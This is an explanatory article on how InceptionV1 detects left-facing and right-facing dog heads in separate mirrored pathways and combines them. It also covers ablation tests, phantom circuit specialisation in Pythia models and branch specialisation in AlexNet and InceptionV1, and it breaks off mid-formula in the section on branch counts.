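# Orientation-specific detectors in image classifiers: how networks split a category into cases and combine them

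## What the units of an image classifier are, and why facing direction is a problem for them

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, contains some units that respond to a dog's head only when it faces left and others that respond only when it faces right. A few layers later, other units take input from both kinds and respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described this arrangement in *Zoom In* and were somewhat surprised by it, because a much cruder one could have worked. The cruder options, and the ways to tell them apart from this one, depend on how such a network computes.

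### Units, weights and the ReLU

An image classifier takes a photograph and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which turns the photograph into a stack of grids of numbers, then turns that stack into another, layer by layer, until it produces the scores. Each grid is one channel, which people who study the insides of these networks also call a unit or neuron. The number in each cell is the unit's activation at that place in the picture. It is high where the image contains what the unit responds to, and low or zero elsewhere.

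Write $x_a(p)$ for the activation of unit $a$ in one layer at position $p$. A unit $b$ in the next layer then has the activation

$$y_b(p) = \max\Big(0,\; c_b + \sum_a \sum_d W_{ab}(d)\, x_a(p+d)\Big)$$

Here $d$ runs over a small neighbourhood, for instance the 5×5 block of cells around $p$. The constant $c_b$ acts as a threshold, and the weights $W_{ab}(d)$ are learned during training. The layer is convolutional because it applies the same weights at every position.

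*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains that the weights between two layers form a four-dimensional array, with two dimensions for relative position, one for the earlier unit and one for the later unit. The weights between any one earlier unit and one later unit form a two-dimensional grid of perhaps 25 numbers, small enough to print as a picture. A positive number in the grid's left-hand column means that the earlier unit excites the later one when active just to its left, and a negative number means that it inhibits the later one.

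The outer "max(0, …)" is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Without it, two consecutive layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the difference between a crude dog detector and a careful one would largely disappear.

### InceptionV1 and the pictures it learned from

The training images came from the version of ImageNet used for a yearly classification contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, of which 120 are dog breeds. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 other classes with breeds to test whether classifiers could make fine distinctions. Each class has 732 to 1,300 photographs, so the 120 breeds have between about 88,000 and 156,000 in total. With so many pictures of dogs in the training set, it is not surprising that the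 network has many dog units.

Each photograph has one label, which doesn't depend on pose, so a whippet gets the same label whichever way it faces. The network isn't trained to report direction. If units for facing direction appear, it is because they help the network identify the breed or some other class.

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues set out the architecture in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). After a few ordinary convolutional layers come nine blocks, which later work calls mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Every block has four parallel branches, and all four read the whole output of the block before:

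- a 1×1 convolution, which combines units at a single position;
- a 1×1 convolution that cuts down the number of channels, then a 3×3 convolution;
- a 1×1 convolution that cuts it down further, then a 5×5 convolution;
- a 3×3 max-pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, then a 1×1 convolution.

The block stacks the outputs of the four branches and passes the stack on. A ReLU follows every convolution, including those that reduce the number of channels. After mixed5b, the network averages each unit over all positions and feeds the 1,024 averages into a final layer, which computes the 1,000 class scores.

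The branches differ a good deal in width. These are the numbers of units that each contributes in the seven blocks from mixed3a to mixed4e, according to Szegedy and colleagues, with the share of the 5×5 branch worked out from them:

| Block | 1×1 | 3×3 | 5×5 | Pooling | Total | Share of 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 | 12.5% |
| mixed3b | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 | 20.0% |
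| mixed4a | 192 | 208 | 48 | 64 | 512 | 9.4% |
| mixed4b | 160 | 224 | 64 | 64 | 512 | 12.5% |
| mixed4c | 128 | 256 | 64 | 64 | 512 | 12.5% |
| mixed4d | 112 | 288 | 64 | 64 | 528 | 12.1% |
| mixed4e | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 | 15.4% |

The 5×5 branch is strictly the smallest only in mixed4a, though it is often called the smallest. The pooling branch is smaller in mixed3b, and the two are the same size in the other five blocks.

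The step that reduces the number of channels makes the weights harder to read. In mixed4b, for example, the 5×5 branch reduces the 512 units of mixed4a to 24 channels before applying the 5×5 convolution. Those 24 channels tend to be an unreadable mixture, so researchers usually multiply the two sets of weights together and look at the product, which connects the 512 units directly to the later ones. This product, which Voss and colleagues call expanded weights, ignores the ReLU between the two steps.

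This mostly seems harmless, but *Visualizing Weights* includes a case where expanded weights mislead. Certain boundary detectors respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. They rely on intermediate units with opposite preferences. Fine texture excites some of these units on the left and inhibits them on the right, and it does the reverse to others. When the weights are multiplied through both layers, the two contributions cancel, so the boundary detector appears not to depend on fine texture. Reading weights across too many layers at once could lead to the same mistake about a unit that joins left-facing and right-facing heads.

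### A shifted dog and a mirrored dog

An invented unit that detects a left-facing head in profile could draw on two earlier units, one for snouts and one for necks. Its weight grid for the snout unit has a 1 in the cell left of centre, and its grid for the neck unit has a 1 in the cell right of centre. Every other weight is zero, and the constant is −1. For a dog with its snout on the left and its neck on the right, the unit outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

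Now move the dog across the picture. The unit applies the same weights everywhere, so it gives the same 1 at the dog's new position. Nothing extra had to be learned. (This is exact only for convenient distances. By mixed4a the grid has shrunk from 224 cells a side to 14, so one cell stands for a step of 16 pixels, and the picture's borders disturb things a little too.)

If the dog is mirrored, the snout is on the right and the neck on the left. At the centre of the head the sum is then 0 + 0 − 1, which the ReLU turns into zero. At the neighbouring positions at most one of the two parts falls in the correct cell, so the output is zero there too, and the unit does not respond to this dog anywhere. To detect it, the network needs another unit with the two grids flipped, and it has to learn those weights separately, from photographs of dogs that face right.

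A response is *invariant* if it stays the same when the image changes. The final average over positions is (nearly) invariant to shifting, so it is about the same whether a dog is on the left or right of the picture. A response is *equivariant* if it changes in a matching, predictable way. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) gives the standard definition, $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$, which means that transforming the image $x$ and then applying the network's function $f$ has the same result as applying $f$ first and transforming its output. For the invented unit and its flipped twin, a left-facing head produces the activations (1, 0) and the mirrored head produces (0, 1). The pair is equivariant because mirroring the image swaps the two activations, and their sum is invariant because it is 1 in both cases.

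Convolution builds in equivariance to shifts. Networks have to learn any other kind in training, and they learn quite a lot of it. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* documents families of units in the early layers of InceptionV1 that are rotated copies of one another, such as curve detectors in ten orientations. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and horizontally flipped pairs, such as dog snout detectors, become common. This is roughly what one would expect from photographs in which animals stand upright but face either way, though the article does not test that explanation. The symmetry is also imperfect, since some families are missing a member and the two units in a pair may have slightly different wiring.

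The test procedure in the original paper is a hint that the network as a whole was not fully invariant to mirroring. Szegedy and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over up to 144 crops of each photograph, half of them mirrored versions of the other half. If the output had been identical for an image and its mirror image, the mirrored crops would not have changed the average. They do not report how much the mirroring alone contributed.

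### Three ways to respond to a dog facing either way

A unit can end up with the same response to left-facing and right-facing dogs by at least three routes.

The invented unit can ignore where the parts are. With a weight of 1 for snouts and necks on both sides, it responds to a dog facing either way. *Zoom In* describes this option as looking for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. But the unit now also gives 1 for two snouts with no neck, and for two necks with no snout. If the weights for a snout on the left and right are $s_L$ and $s_R$, and those for a neck are $n_L$ and $n_R$, the two real dogs score $s_L + n_R$ and $s_R + n_L$, while the two false combinations score $s_L + s_R$ and $n_L + n_R$. Both pairs add up to the same total, so no choice of weights lets a single unit that takes snouts and necks as direct inputs score both dogs above both false combinations. It is less clear how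 much this matters in practice, since photographs with two snouts and no neck are rare, and a jumble may be good enough for most of ImageNet.

A unit can also keep track of position and still respond the same way to both facing directions if it relies on parts and layouts that are their own mirror images. Fur texture looks much the same after mirroring, and so does the triangle of two eyes and a nose in a face that looks straight at the camera. This works less well for a head in profile, which has few such parts. If every grid of weights in every layer were mirror-symmetric, the network could not distinguish an edge that leans left from one that leans right.

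The network can instead detect each facing direction separately and combine the results. One unit responds to the left-facing head, another to the right-facing head, and a later unit adds their outputs. An image with two snouts no longer passes, because it scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 in both units. This depends on the ReLU in each of the two units, without which their sum would be the same as the jumble. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". It uses more units than a jumble does, and the network has to learn every asymmetric part twice at some point.

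These routes produce different weights and unit responses. In a jumble, the weights from a single snout unit are broad and extend to both sides of the centre. A network that relies on symmetric parts has symmetric grids, and their input units respond the same way to a part and its mirror image. Separate detection requires pairs of units with flipped grids, each responding to only one facing direction, and a later unit with positive weights from both. A real network may well mix all three. The join also need not happen early, since the last layer alone could add up evidence from left-facing and right-facing units for each breed.

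When a network detects left-facing and right-facing cases separately over several layers, the chain of left-facing detectors, in which left-facing parts feed left-facing heads and so on, is one *pathway*, and the chain of right-facing detectors is another. Pathways exist only in the learned weights, whereas designers build branches into the architecture. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021), which is about features of one type gathering in one branch, defines branches as sequences of layers that temporarily have no access to the information running in parallel. Every InceptionV1 block has four branches, whatever the training data. Nothing in the architecture separates the left-facing pathway from the right-facing one, so units in one can inhibit units in the other at the next layer, and both pathways may run through the same branch.

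### How researchers find out what a unit responds to

Nobody labels the units, so researchers have to infer that one is, for example, a "left-facing dog head detector". Two methods supply most of the evidence. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and change the image step by step to increase the unit's activation. Without further constraints, the result is mostly high-frequency noise. One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. The other method is to run the training photographs through the network and collect the ones that activate the unit most strongly, which are called dataset examples.

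Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the unit's activation, while a photograph also contains things that just happened to be in the frame. But an optimised image usually shows only one kind of thing that excites the unit, and a wide range of photographs can reveal others. For example, the optimised image for unit 143 of mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several optimised images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the strongly activating photographs included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Researchers can also test a supposed mirrored pair by flipping the photographs that activate one unit and seeing whether the other now responds. OpenAI has published visualisations of every unit in several vision models, in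 a tool called Microscope, so that outsiders can check such claims.

Some units, called *polysemantic* units, don't fit any single description. Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and *Zoom In* reports no property that all three share. A unit that responds to dog heads facing either way also responds to two things that look different, but both are dog heads, and combining them is useful for classification. Polysemantic units make weights harder to interpret, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

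The likely cause is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. A feature here means any property of the image that a unit, or a weighted combination of units, responds to. Superposition is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. For example, Olah and colleagues found that mixed4c has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below, and that the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom occupy the same spot in a photograph, so later layers can still distinguish them. A unit that looks like a left-facing dog detector may therefore also carry some information about cars, and a layer may contain a left-facing dog feature that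 no single unit represents.

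## The dog head circuit in InceptionV1: reading the weights and removing a unit

The best-known evidence that InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately is a circuit that Olah and colleagues traced by hand in *Zoom In*. Three of the circuit's four layers contain two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, which inhibit each other at each step. The pathways then combine in units that respond to heads facing either way.

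Reading the weights shows what such a circuit would compute if nothing else interfered, but not how much the network relies on it. The only published evidence on that seems to be one line in a set of slides.

### Fourteen units in four layers

In the online article, Olah and colleagues link each unit in the circuit diagram to a page that shows its weights. The links lead to 14 units:

| Block | Units |
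|---|---|
| mixed3b | 303, 404 |
| mixed4a | 222, 234, 308, 325 |
| mixed4b | 384, 409, 418, 429, 431, 443 |
| mixed4c | 254, 407 |

The evidence that these units detect dog heads comes from optimised images and photographs that strongly activate them. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 talk, Olah uses mixed4b 409 to show how photographs alone could mislead. The unit responds to pictures of dog heads, but so would a snout detector that takes in a large part of the picture, or a detector for a fur texture that occurs only on heads. The optimised image makes both alternatives less likely because it contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as a head. For a unit that responds to heads in any pose, the optimised image shows a geometry that no real dog could have, probably because a single picture has to excite the weights for several poses at once.

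The researchers picked these units by hand, which calls for caution. According to the slides, InceptionV1 has about 10,000 units, of which the team understood about 3,000 quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 units, then the team understood only about a quarter of the units in later layers. Those later layers contain 12 of the 14 units in the dog head circuit. Anyone who searches thousands of units for some that fit together will end up with a tidier circuit than is typical of the network. The weight pages help a little, because they show each unit's 50 strongest connections to the layer before and the layer after, whether or not those connections fit the proposed circuit.

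### Inhibition between the pathways

A left-facing unit excites left-facing units in the next layer and inhibits right-facing ones. Its mirrored partner does the reverse. Let $a$ and $a'$ be a mirrored pair in one layer and $b$ and $b'$ a mirrored pair in the next. In the notation for weights introduced earlier, with $d_x$ for the horizontal offset and $d_y$ for the vertical one, perfect mirror symmetry would mean

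$$W_{ab}(d_x, d_y) = W_{a'b'}(-d_x, d_y), \qquad W_{ab'}(d_x, d_y) = W_{a'b}(-d_x, d_y)$$

The first equation covers the excitatory connections within each pathway, and the second covers the inhibitory ones between pathways. Learned weights satisfy such equations only approximately.

The weights in *Zoom In* can overstate inhibition because they are expanded weights, which leave out the ReLU after the narrow step inside each branch. As an invented example, suppose one channel of the narrow step computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(l - r)$, where $l$ is the activation of a left-facing unit and $r$ that of a right-facing one, and a later unit adds this channel with a weight of 1. The expanded weights are then +1 for $l$ and −1 for $r$, so the right-facing unit appears to inhibit the later one. But with $l = 0$ and $r = 3$, the channel outputs 0, not −3. The right-facing unit can cancel the evidence from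 $l$, but it can't reduce evidence that arrives through other channels. If the narrow step instead passed on $l$ and $r$ in separate channels, and the later unit gave them weights of +1 and −1, the right-facing unit could reduce that other evidence too, yet the expanded weights would be the same.

This probably affects much of the circuit. If the unit numbers follow the order of the branches in the table of branch widths, then units 384 to 447 of mixed4b are its 5×5 branch, which contains all six of the circuit's mixed4b units. In that case, everything these six units receive from mixed4a goes through the same 24 channels and the ReLU that the expanded weights leave out. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports examples of branch specialisation in the 5×5 branch of every block from mixed4a to mixed4e. The pathways may well inhibit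 each other, but that claim needs to be checked on real activations as well as on multiplied weights.

### Where the head and the snout have to be

The spatial layout of the weights is harder to dismiss. Olah and colleagues illustrate what they call "head with neck" units with the weights from units 222 and 308 in mixed4a to units 429 and 443 in mixed4b. An animal facing left has its head to the left of its neck, and one facing right has its head to the right. The head-with-neck units respond to the head only on the correct side, so they detect a particular arrangement of parts rather than a jumble.

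The joining step also depends on position. Unit 418 of mixed4b responds to heads facing either way and takes input from units 222, 234, 235 and 308 of mixed4a. (The overall diagram has a unit 325 and no 235, so either there is a fifth mixed4a unit or a link has two digits swapped.) Unit 418 uses different grids of weights for left-facing and right-facing heads, although sharing one grid would be the simplest way to join them. The excitatory region extends from the centre in one direction for left-facing heads and in the opposite direction for right-facing heads, so that the snouts end up at the same point.

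Suppose, for example, that each head detector is most active at the centre of the head, and that the snout is one cell further forward. A left-facing head centred at column 6 and a right-facing head centred at column 4 then both have their snouts at column 5. If the joined unit has a positive weight one cell to its right for left-facing heads and one cell to its left for right-facing heads, it is active at column 5 in both cases. Later units could then use its position to locate the snout without information about which way the dog faces. If the two grids of weights were identical, the joined unit's responses to the two heads would be two columns apart.

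Unit 418 is in the same block as the head-with-neck units 429 and 443 and shares two inputs with them, units 222 and 308. So the network computes a unit for which direction no longer matters in the same step as the direction-specific head-with-neck units, rather than keeping the directions apart until one final join. This matters for the removal test below because removing a head-with-neck unit doesn't affect unit 418 or its inputs.

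### Routes around the two pathways

In a footnote, Olah and colleagues concede that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors by more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways. They don't say how strong these routes are. The network may detect heads mainly through the two pathways, but if the direct routes are strong, it might rely mainly on a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, with the pathways as a refinement.

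The drawn weights are too small a part of the total to settle this. A 5×5 unit in mixed4b has 12,800 expanded weights, from 512 units at 25 positions each. The four inputs shown for unit 418 account for 100 of them, or 0.8%. *Visualizing Weights* explains that the researchers generally looked at the largest weights because the long tail of small ones is impractical to inspect. They did not know how much the small weights contribute, but suspected it could be a good deal because many units respond to several unrelated things.

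Many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. In an invented example, if the 100 drawn weights had an average size of 0.1 and the other 12,700 an average size of 0.005, the drawn ones would total 10 and the rest 63.5. In a real unit, many small positive and negative contributions would cancel. How far they cancel depends on which units are active together, so we can't answer the question by counting weights.

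### A toy version of the join

A very small invented network shows what the inhibition adds. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence, at one place in the picture, for a left-facing and a right-facing dog head. Then define

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}(l - r), \qquad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(r - l), \qquad U = \mathrm{ReLU}(L + R)$$

$L$ is the left-facing unit, $R$ is the right-facing unit, and $U$ is the unit that combines them. The table compares $U$ with a cruder unit that only adds up the evidence.

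| Evidence $(l, r)$ | $L$ | $R$ | $U$ | Plain sum $l + r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The two designs produce the same output for a head that clearly faces one way, but differ when the evidence is mixed. The plain sum is highest for (2, 2), while $U$ is zero there because each side cancels the other before the join. Here, $U$ always equals $|l - r|$.

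An OR is true if at least one of its inputs is true, and an XOR (exclusive or) is true only if exactly one is. When each piece of evidence is either 0 or 1, $U$ is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it computes XOR. The plain sum is 2 for (1, 1), so with a threshold of 1 it works as an OR.

Olah and colleagues claim only that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties, and the toy network shows why that wording is sensible. The inhibition need not be as strong as the excitation. Let its relative strength be $\beta$, so that $L = \mathrm{ReLU}(l - \beta r)$ and $R = \mathrm{ReLU}(r - \beta l)$. For the evidence (2, 2), the joined unit then outputs $4(1 - \beta)$, which is 0 when $\beta = 1$, 2 when $\beta = 0.5$ and 4 when $\beta = 0$, where the circuit becomes the plain sum again. The clear cases stay at 3 throughout, so any $\beta$ above 0.25 ranks the mixed case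 below them in this example. For evidence of 0 or 1, $\beta$ must be above 0.5.

Weak inhibition also builds up over several layers. If the evidence is (3, 2), which leans only slightly to the left, and the inhibition strength is $\beta = 0.5$, the values after one step are $3 - 1 = 2$ and $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. After a second step they are $2 - 0.25 = 1.75$ and zero, since $0.5 - 1$ is negative. The second step removes the right-facing interpretation, which is one reason a network might keep two pathways for several layers instead of one.

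A dog that looks straight at the camera might produce mixed evidence. A photograph of two dogs facing each other normally doesn't, because the units compute separately at each position and the two heads are in different places. If the inhibition is strong and the direct routes are weak, the joined unit should respond less to a frontal face than to a profile. Olah and colleagues mention that a 3D model could supply synthetic dog heads from different angles, which would be a good way to test this. If the unit responds just as well to frontal faces, something other than the two pathways must be contributing to its response.

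The toy network also shows how expanded weights can hide a join. Without the ReLUs, $L + R$ becomes $(l - r) + (r - l)$, which is zero for every picture. Anyone who multiplied the weights through both steps would conclude that the joined unit ignores dog heads. The boundary detectors described earlier have the same problem. One remedy in *Visualizing Weights* is to compute the gradient, or how much the output changes with each input, for a particular picture. At (3, 0) the gradient of $U$ is +1 for $l$ and −1 for $r$, and at (0, 3) the signs are reversed, so the two cases can be seen separately. *Zoom In* mostly avoids the problem by reading the circuit one block at a time.

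### Edges, S-curves and people beside animals

The first two layers of InceptionV1 use the same arithmetic. Many first-layer units are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle, and they almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. For an upright edge, one filter in the pair responds when the left side is light and the right side dark, and the other responds to the reverse. Second-layer units called complex Gabor units take positive input from both, so they respond to the edge whichever side is dark. They also combine several filters at similar angles, so their response doesn't depend much on the edge's exact position.

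If $l$ and $r$ now stand for the brightness to the left and right of the edge, the two filters compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(l - r)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - l)$, and their sum is the $U$ of the toy network. This XOR-like behaviour is desirable for edges because an evenly bright patch contains no edge and should score zero. For dogs, it helps to rule out two snouts pointing in opposite directions at one spot, which are probably not a dog, but it can also suppress the response to a frontal face, which certainly is one.

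*Zoom In* treats union over cases as a "motif", a pattern that recurs in many circuits of a network, and proposes more broadly that whole circuits recur across models. The equivariance article by Olah and colleagues shows mirrored pairs of detectors in InceptionV1 for dog snouts, S-curves, and a human beside an animal. The S-curve pairs are especially clear examples because no rotation turns an S into its mirror image, so the two detectors must differ by a reflection. The mirror image of a simple arc is also a rotation of it, so a mirrored pair of arc detectors could equally well be a rotated pair.

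A mirrored pair can form in a single step, as it does with the human-beside-animal units. One responds to a person on the left with an animal on the right, and the other to the reverse. Human detectors excite the human side of each unit and inhibit the other side, while a second group, mainly dog detectors, does the opposite. Both units take the same inputs, and only their grids of weights are flipped. A mirrored pair alone is therefore not evidence of two pathways. Evidence of two pathways requires left-facing units to feed left-facing units again in a later layer, as they do in the dog head circuit.

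The article also shows how the dog head circuit joins its two cases. The weights from the left-facing head detectors to the joined unit are a flipped version of those from the right-facing ones. This fits the account in *Zoom In*, but it isn't independent confirmation, because largely the same people are describing the same circuit. The complex Gabor units and the human-beside-animal units support the general idea better, since they involve different features and layers.

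### Removing the right-facing unit

As evidence that the team wasn't fooling itself, Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals facing right. This is stronger evidence than the weights because it tests how the network uses the unit, including through direct routes and small weights. The result is a little surprising, since unit 418 should still respond to right-facing heads after the edit. It suggests that later layers need the head-and-neck detector for something that 418 doesn't provide.

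The slides don't include the number of pictures tested, how many the network got wrong before and after the removal, or the results for animals facing left. Without those left-facing results, the unit might matter for animals whichever way they face. There is also no comparison with removing another unit, and it isn't clear whether "dropping" meant setting the unit's activation to zero or cutting particular connections. The slides refer to animals, not dogs, so the unit may be less specific to dogs than the circuit's name implies.

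The same team went much further with curve detectors, writing a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers by hand. The resulting detectors behaved much like the learned ones. *Zoom In* promised a similar follow-up on dog heads, which would analyse the circuit in depth and test the theory by editing the weights. The online journal Distill, which published the series, lists nine articles in it, none about the dog head circuit. The follow-up does not seem to have appeared elsewhere, and there seems to be no independent replication.

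The closest outside work, *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), describes a way to extract circuits automatically by removing connections from a network while preserving one unit's activations on a chosen set of pictures. One unit it studies responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, and the researchers extracted a subcircuit for each category. As a control, they split the same pictures into two random halves and extracted a subcircuit for each half, expecting the two to be the same. Applying this method to pictures of left-facing and right-facing dogs would be a reasonable way to find the two pathways without picking the units by hand.

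### What a decisive removal test would measure

A proper version of the experiment is not complicated. It would start from photographs of animals that clearly face one way, and use each photograph together with its mirror image. That gives left-facing and right-facing sets with the same animals, backgrounds and lighting. Let $A_L$ and $A_R$ be the network's accuracy on the two sets before the removal, and $A'_L$ and $A'_R$ its accuracy afterwards. The quantity of interest is

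$$D = (A_R - A'_R) - (A_L - A'_L)$$

which is the extra damage to right-facing animals. Suppose that accuracy starts at 70% on both sides, and that removing the right-facing unit brings it down to 55% for right-facing animals and 69% for left-facing ones. (Again, these numbers are invented.) Then $D$ is 14 percentage points. Removing the left-facing partner should give about −14. A unit that matters for animals whichever way they face would lower both accuracies by the same amount and give a $D$ near zero, however large the damage.

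The test also needs control units, ideally a few dozen, from the same branch. They should be about as active on the same photographs and have outgoing weights of similar size, but show no preference for a direction. Their values of $D$ would show how much left-right difference arises by chance. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) makes a similar comparison, ranking units in a VGG-16 trained to classify 365 kinds of scene by their impact on accuracy. Ranking the mixed4b units by $D$ would show whether 429 and 443 are unusual.

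A small $D$ would be harder to interpret than a large one, because several right-facing units may carry the same information and compensate when one is removed. So the experiment should also remove right-facing units in groups, and record the activation of the joined units along with the final accuracy. If the joined units stop responding to right-facing heads but the accuracy does not change, the circuit works as described and the network has other ways to recognise the dog.

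### Two circuits that do the same thing

Even an accurate diagram of two separate pathways would not show whether the network uses them for different things. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a case where it would have been wrong to assume that it does. They studied five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some filler, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The researchers tested five conditions, drawing the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control mixture. For each condition they extracted a circuit three times per model, 75 circuits in all, with an algorithm that deletes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes.

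Most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words came from the extraction. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections, but two circuits extracted from the same band shared only 39%. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model uses separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

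The researchers then tested the effect of these differences by adding the connections found only for one band to the core that all five circuits shared, and measuring accuracy on every band. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the five models, the other bands gained 81% to 97% as much as the band the connections came from. The researchers call this difference in structure without a difference in function *phantom specialization*.

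They also showed that their method could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate removal experiments had already confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. In those six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer of about −6%.

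How far this applies to dog heads is debatable. Nobody used a pruning algorithm to find the dog head pathways, so the noise of such algorithms can't explain them. Optimised images and photographs also indicate that the left-facing and right-facing units respond to different things, whereas the language-model circuits differed only in their lists of connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues explicitly leave out specialisation among features inside a component, which is closer to what the dog units would be. But their study shows the risk of seeing two pathways in the weights and inferring that the network needs one for each direction, since the same kind of inference failed there. The direct routes in InceptionV1 are an obvious reason it could fail here too.

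A transfer test would show whether the specialisation is real. One would silence the right-facing units in all three layers, leave the rest of the network intact, and measure accuracy on photographs facing each way, then do the same for the left-facing units. If the pathways are specialised, the network should keep its accuracy on photographs facing the intact pathway's direction and lose it on the others; if not, accuracy should fall about equally on both. It would be sensible to repeat the test with different replacement values, such as zero and the unit's average activation. In the copying task, the circuits had a small advantage on their own band when the researchers replaced activations with values from altered prompts, but the advantage was not significant when they used zeros or averages.

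Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between prompts with rare and common words, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. A more specific swap in the dog head circuit would start with a photograph of a left-facing dog with its head in the middle of the picture, and replace only the activations of mixed4a units 222 and 308 with those from the mirrored photograph. The network would then represent a right-facing head on a left-facing dog's body. If the published account is correct, unit 418 should respond about as strongly as before, because it responds to heads facing either way. The head-with-neck units 429 and 443 should respond much less, because the neck would be on the wrong side.

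## Counting which features sit in which branch

The main evidence on branch specialisation, the gathering of similar features in one branch, comes from *Branch Specialization* and concerns colour, curves and shapes. It does not directly show whether the left-facing and right-facing pathways of the dog head circuit run through different branches of each Inception block, though one might guess that they do because they inhibit each other.

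In an ordinary layer, the order of the units is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes, so a curve detector is as likely to be unit 5 as unit 200. In a layer with branches, units can be swapped this way only within a branch, because a unit in the 5×5 branch gets input from different intermediate channels than a unit in the 3×3 branch.

### AlexNet's two halves

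The earliest known example resulted from the limited memory of graphics cards. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the classifier known as AlexNet on two cards with 3 GB of memory each because it was too big for one. They put half the units of each convolutional layer on each card, including 48 of the 96 first-layer units, and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Second-layer units receive input only from first-layer units on their own card, while third-layer units receive input from the second-layer units on both cards.

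After training, the first-layer units on one card were mostly edge and stripe detectors that ignored colour, and those on the other were mostly colour detectors. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that this happened in every run, whatever the random starting weights, though which card had which kind of detector could vary. They don't give the number of runs. Voss and colleagues found that the split continues in the second layer. AlexNet separates its halves again in the fourth and fifth layers, but the pattern there is very subtle, with dozens of small clusters of units instead of one overall division. Voss and colleagues admit that they could be seeing patterns in noise.

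Parallel branches may not specialise in every training run. Tamura (*An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, 2024) built a version of AlexNet with two separate streams through all five convolutional layers and trained 16 copies, with some variation in batch size and learning rate. Tamura gave each first-layer filter a colour index of $(1 - r)/2$, where $r$ is the lowest correlation between its weights for red, green and blue. A filter with the same weights for all three colours scores 0. The two streams differed significantly in colour index in 12 of the 16 copies. They differed in orientation selectivity in 10, in preferred fineness of pattern in 10, and in all three in 8.

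The colour split was more consistent across copies in the deeper layers. The streams differed in colour in 15 of the 16 copies at the second and third layers and in all 16 at the fourth and fifth, so some copies with no clear split in the first layer developed one later. The size of the first-layer split had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.026), which suggests that a network doesn't need this split to classify well.

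Tamura also deleted one stream at a time by setting its output to zero. In one copy of the network, the correct label was among the five best guesses for 52% of pictures before the deletion and 22% or 29% after, depending on the stream. In 27 of the 32 deletions, accuracy fell significantly more for living things than for other classes, and the gap tended to be larger when the deleted stream had more colour detectors. So, unlike the Pythia circuits for rare and common words, the streams differ somewhat in what they do for the network, but both matter for all kinds of pictures.

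### Nine colour detectors and thirty curve detectors

Voss and colleagues counted features by branch in InceptionV1. In the block mixed3a, all nine detectors that distinguish black-and-white from coloured regions are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the block's 256 units. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related features are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of 480 units. The 5×5 branch of mixed4a seems to specialise in complex shapes and 3D geometry, but the team had not fully classified that block and gave no count.

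If a category has $n$ units in a block of $N$, and chance alone decides which units they are, the probability that all of them fall in a branch of $K$ units is

$$P = \frac{K}{N} \cdot \frac{K-1}{N-1} \cdots \frac{K-n+1}{N-n+1}$$

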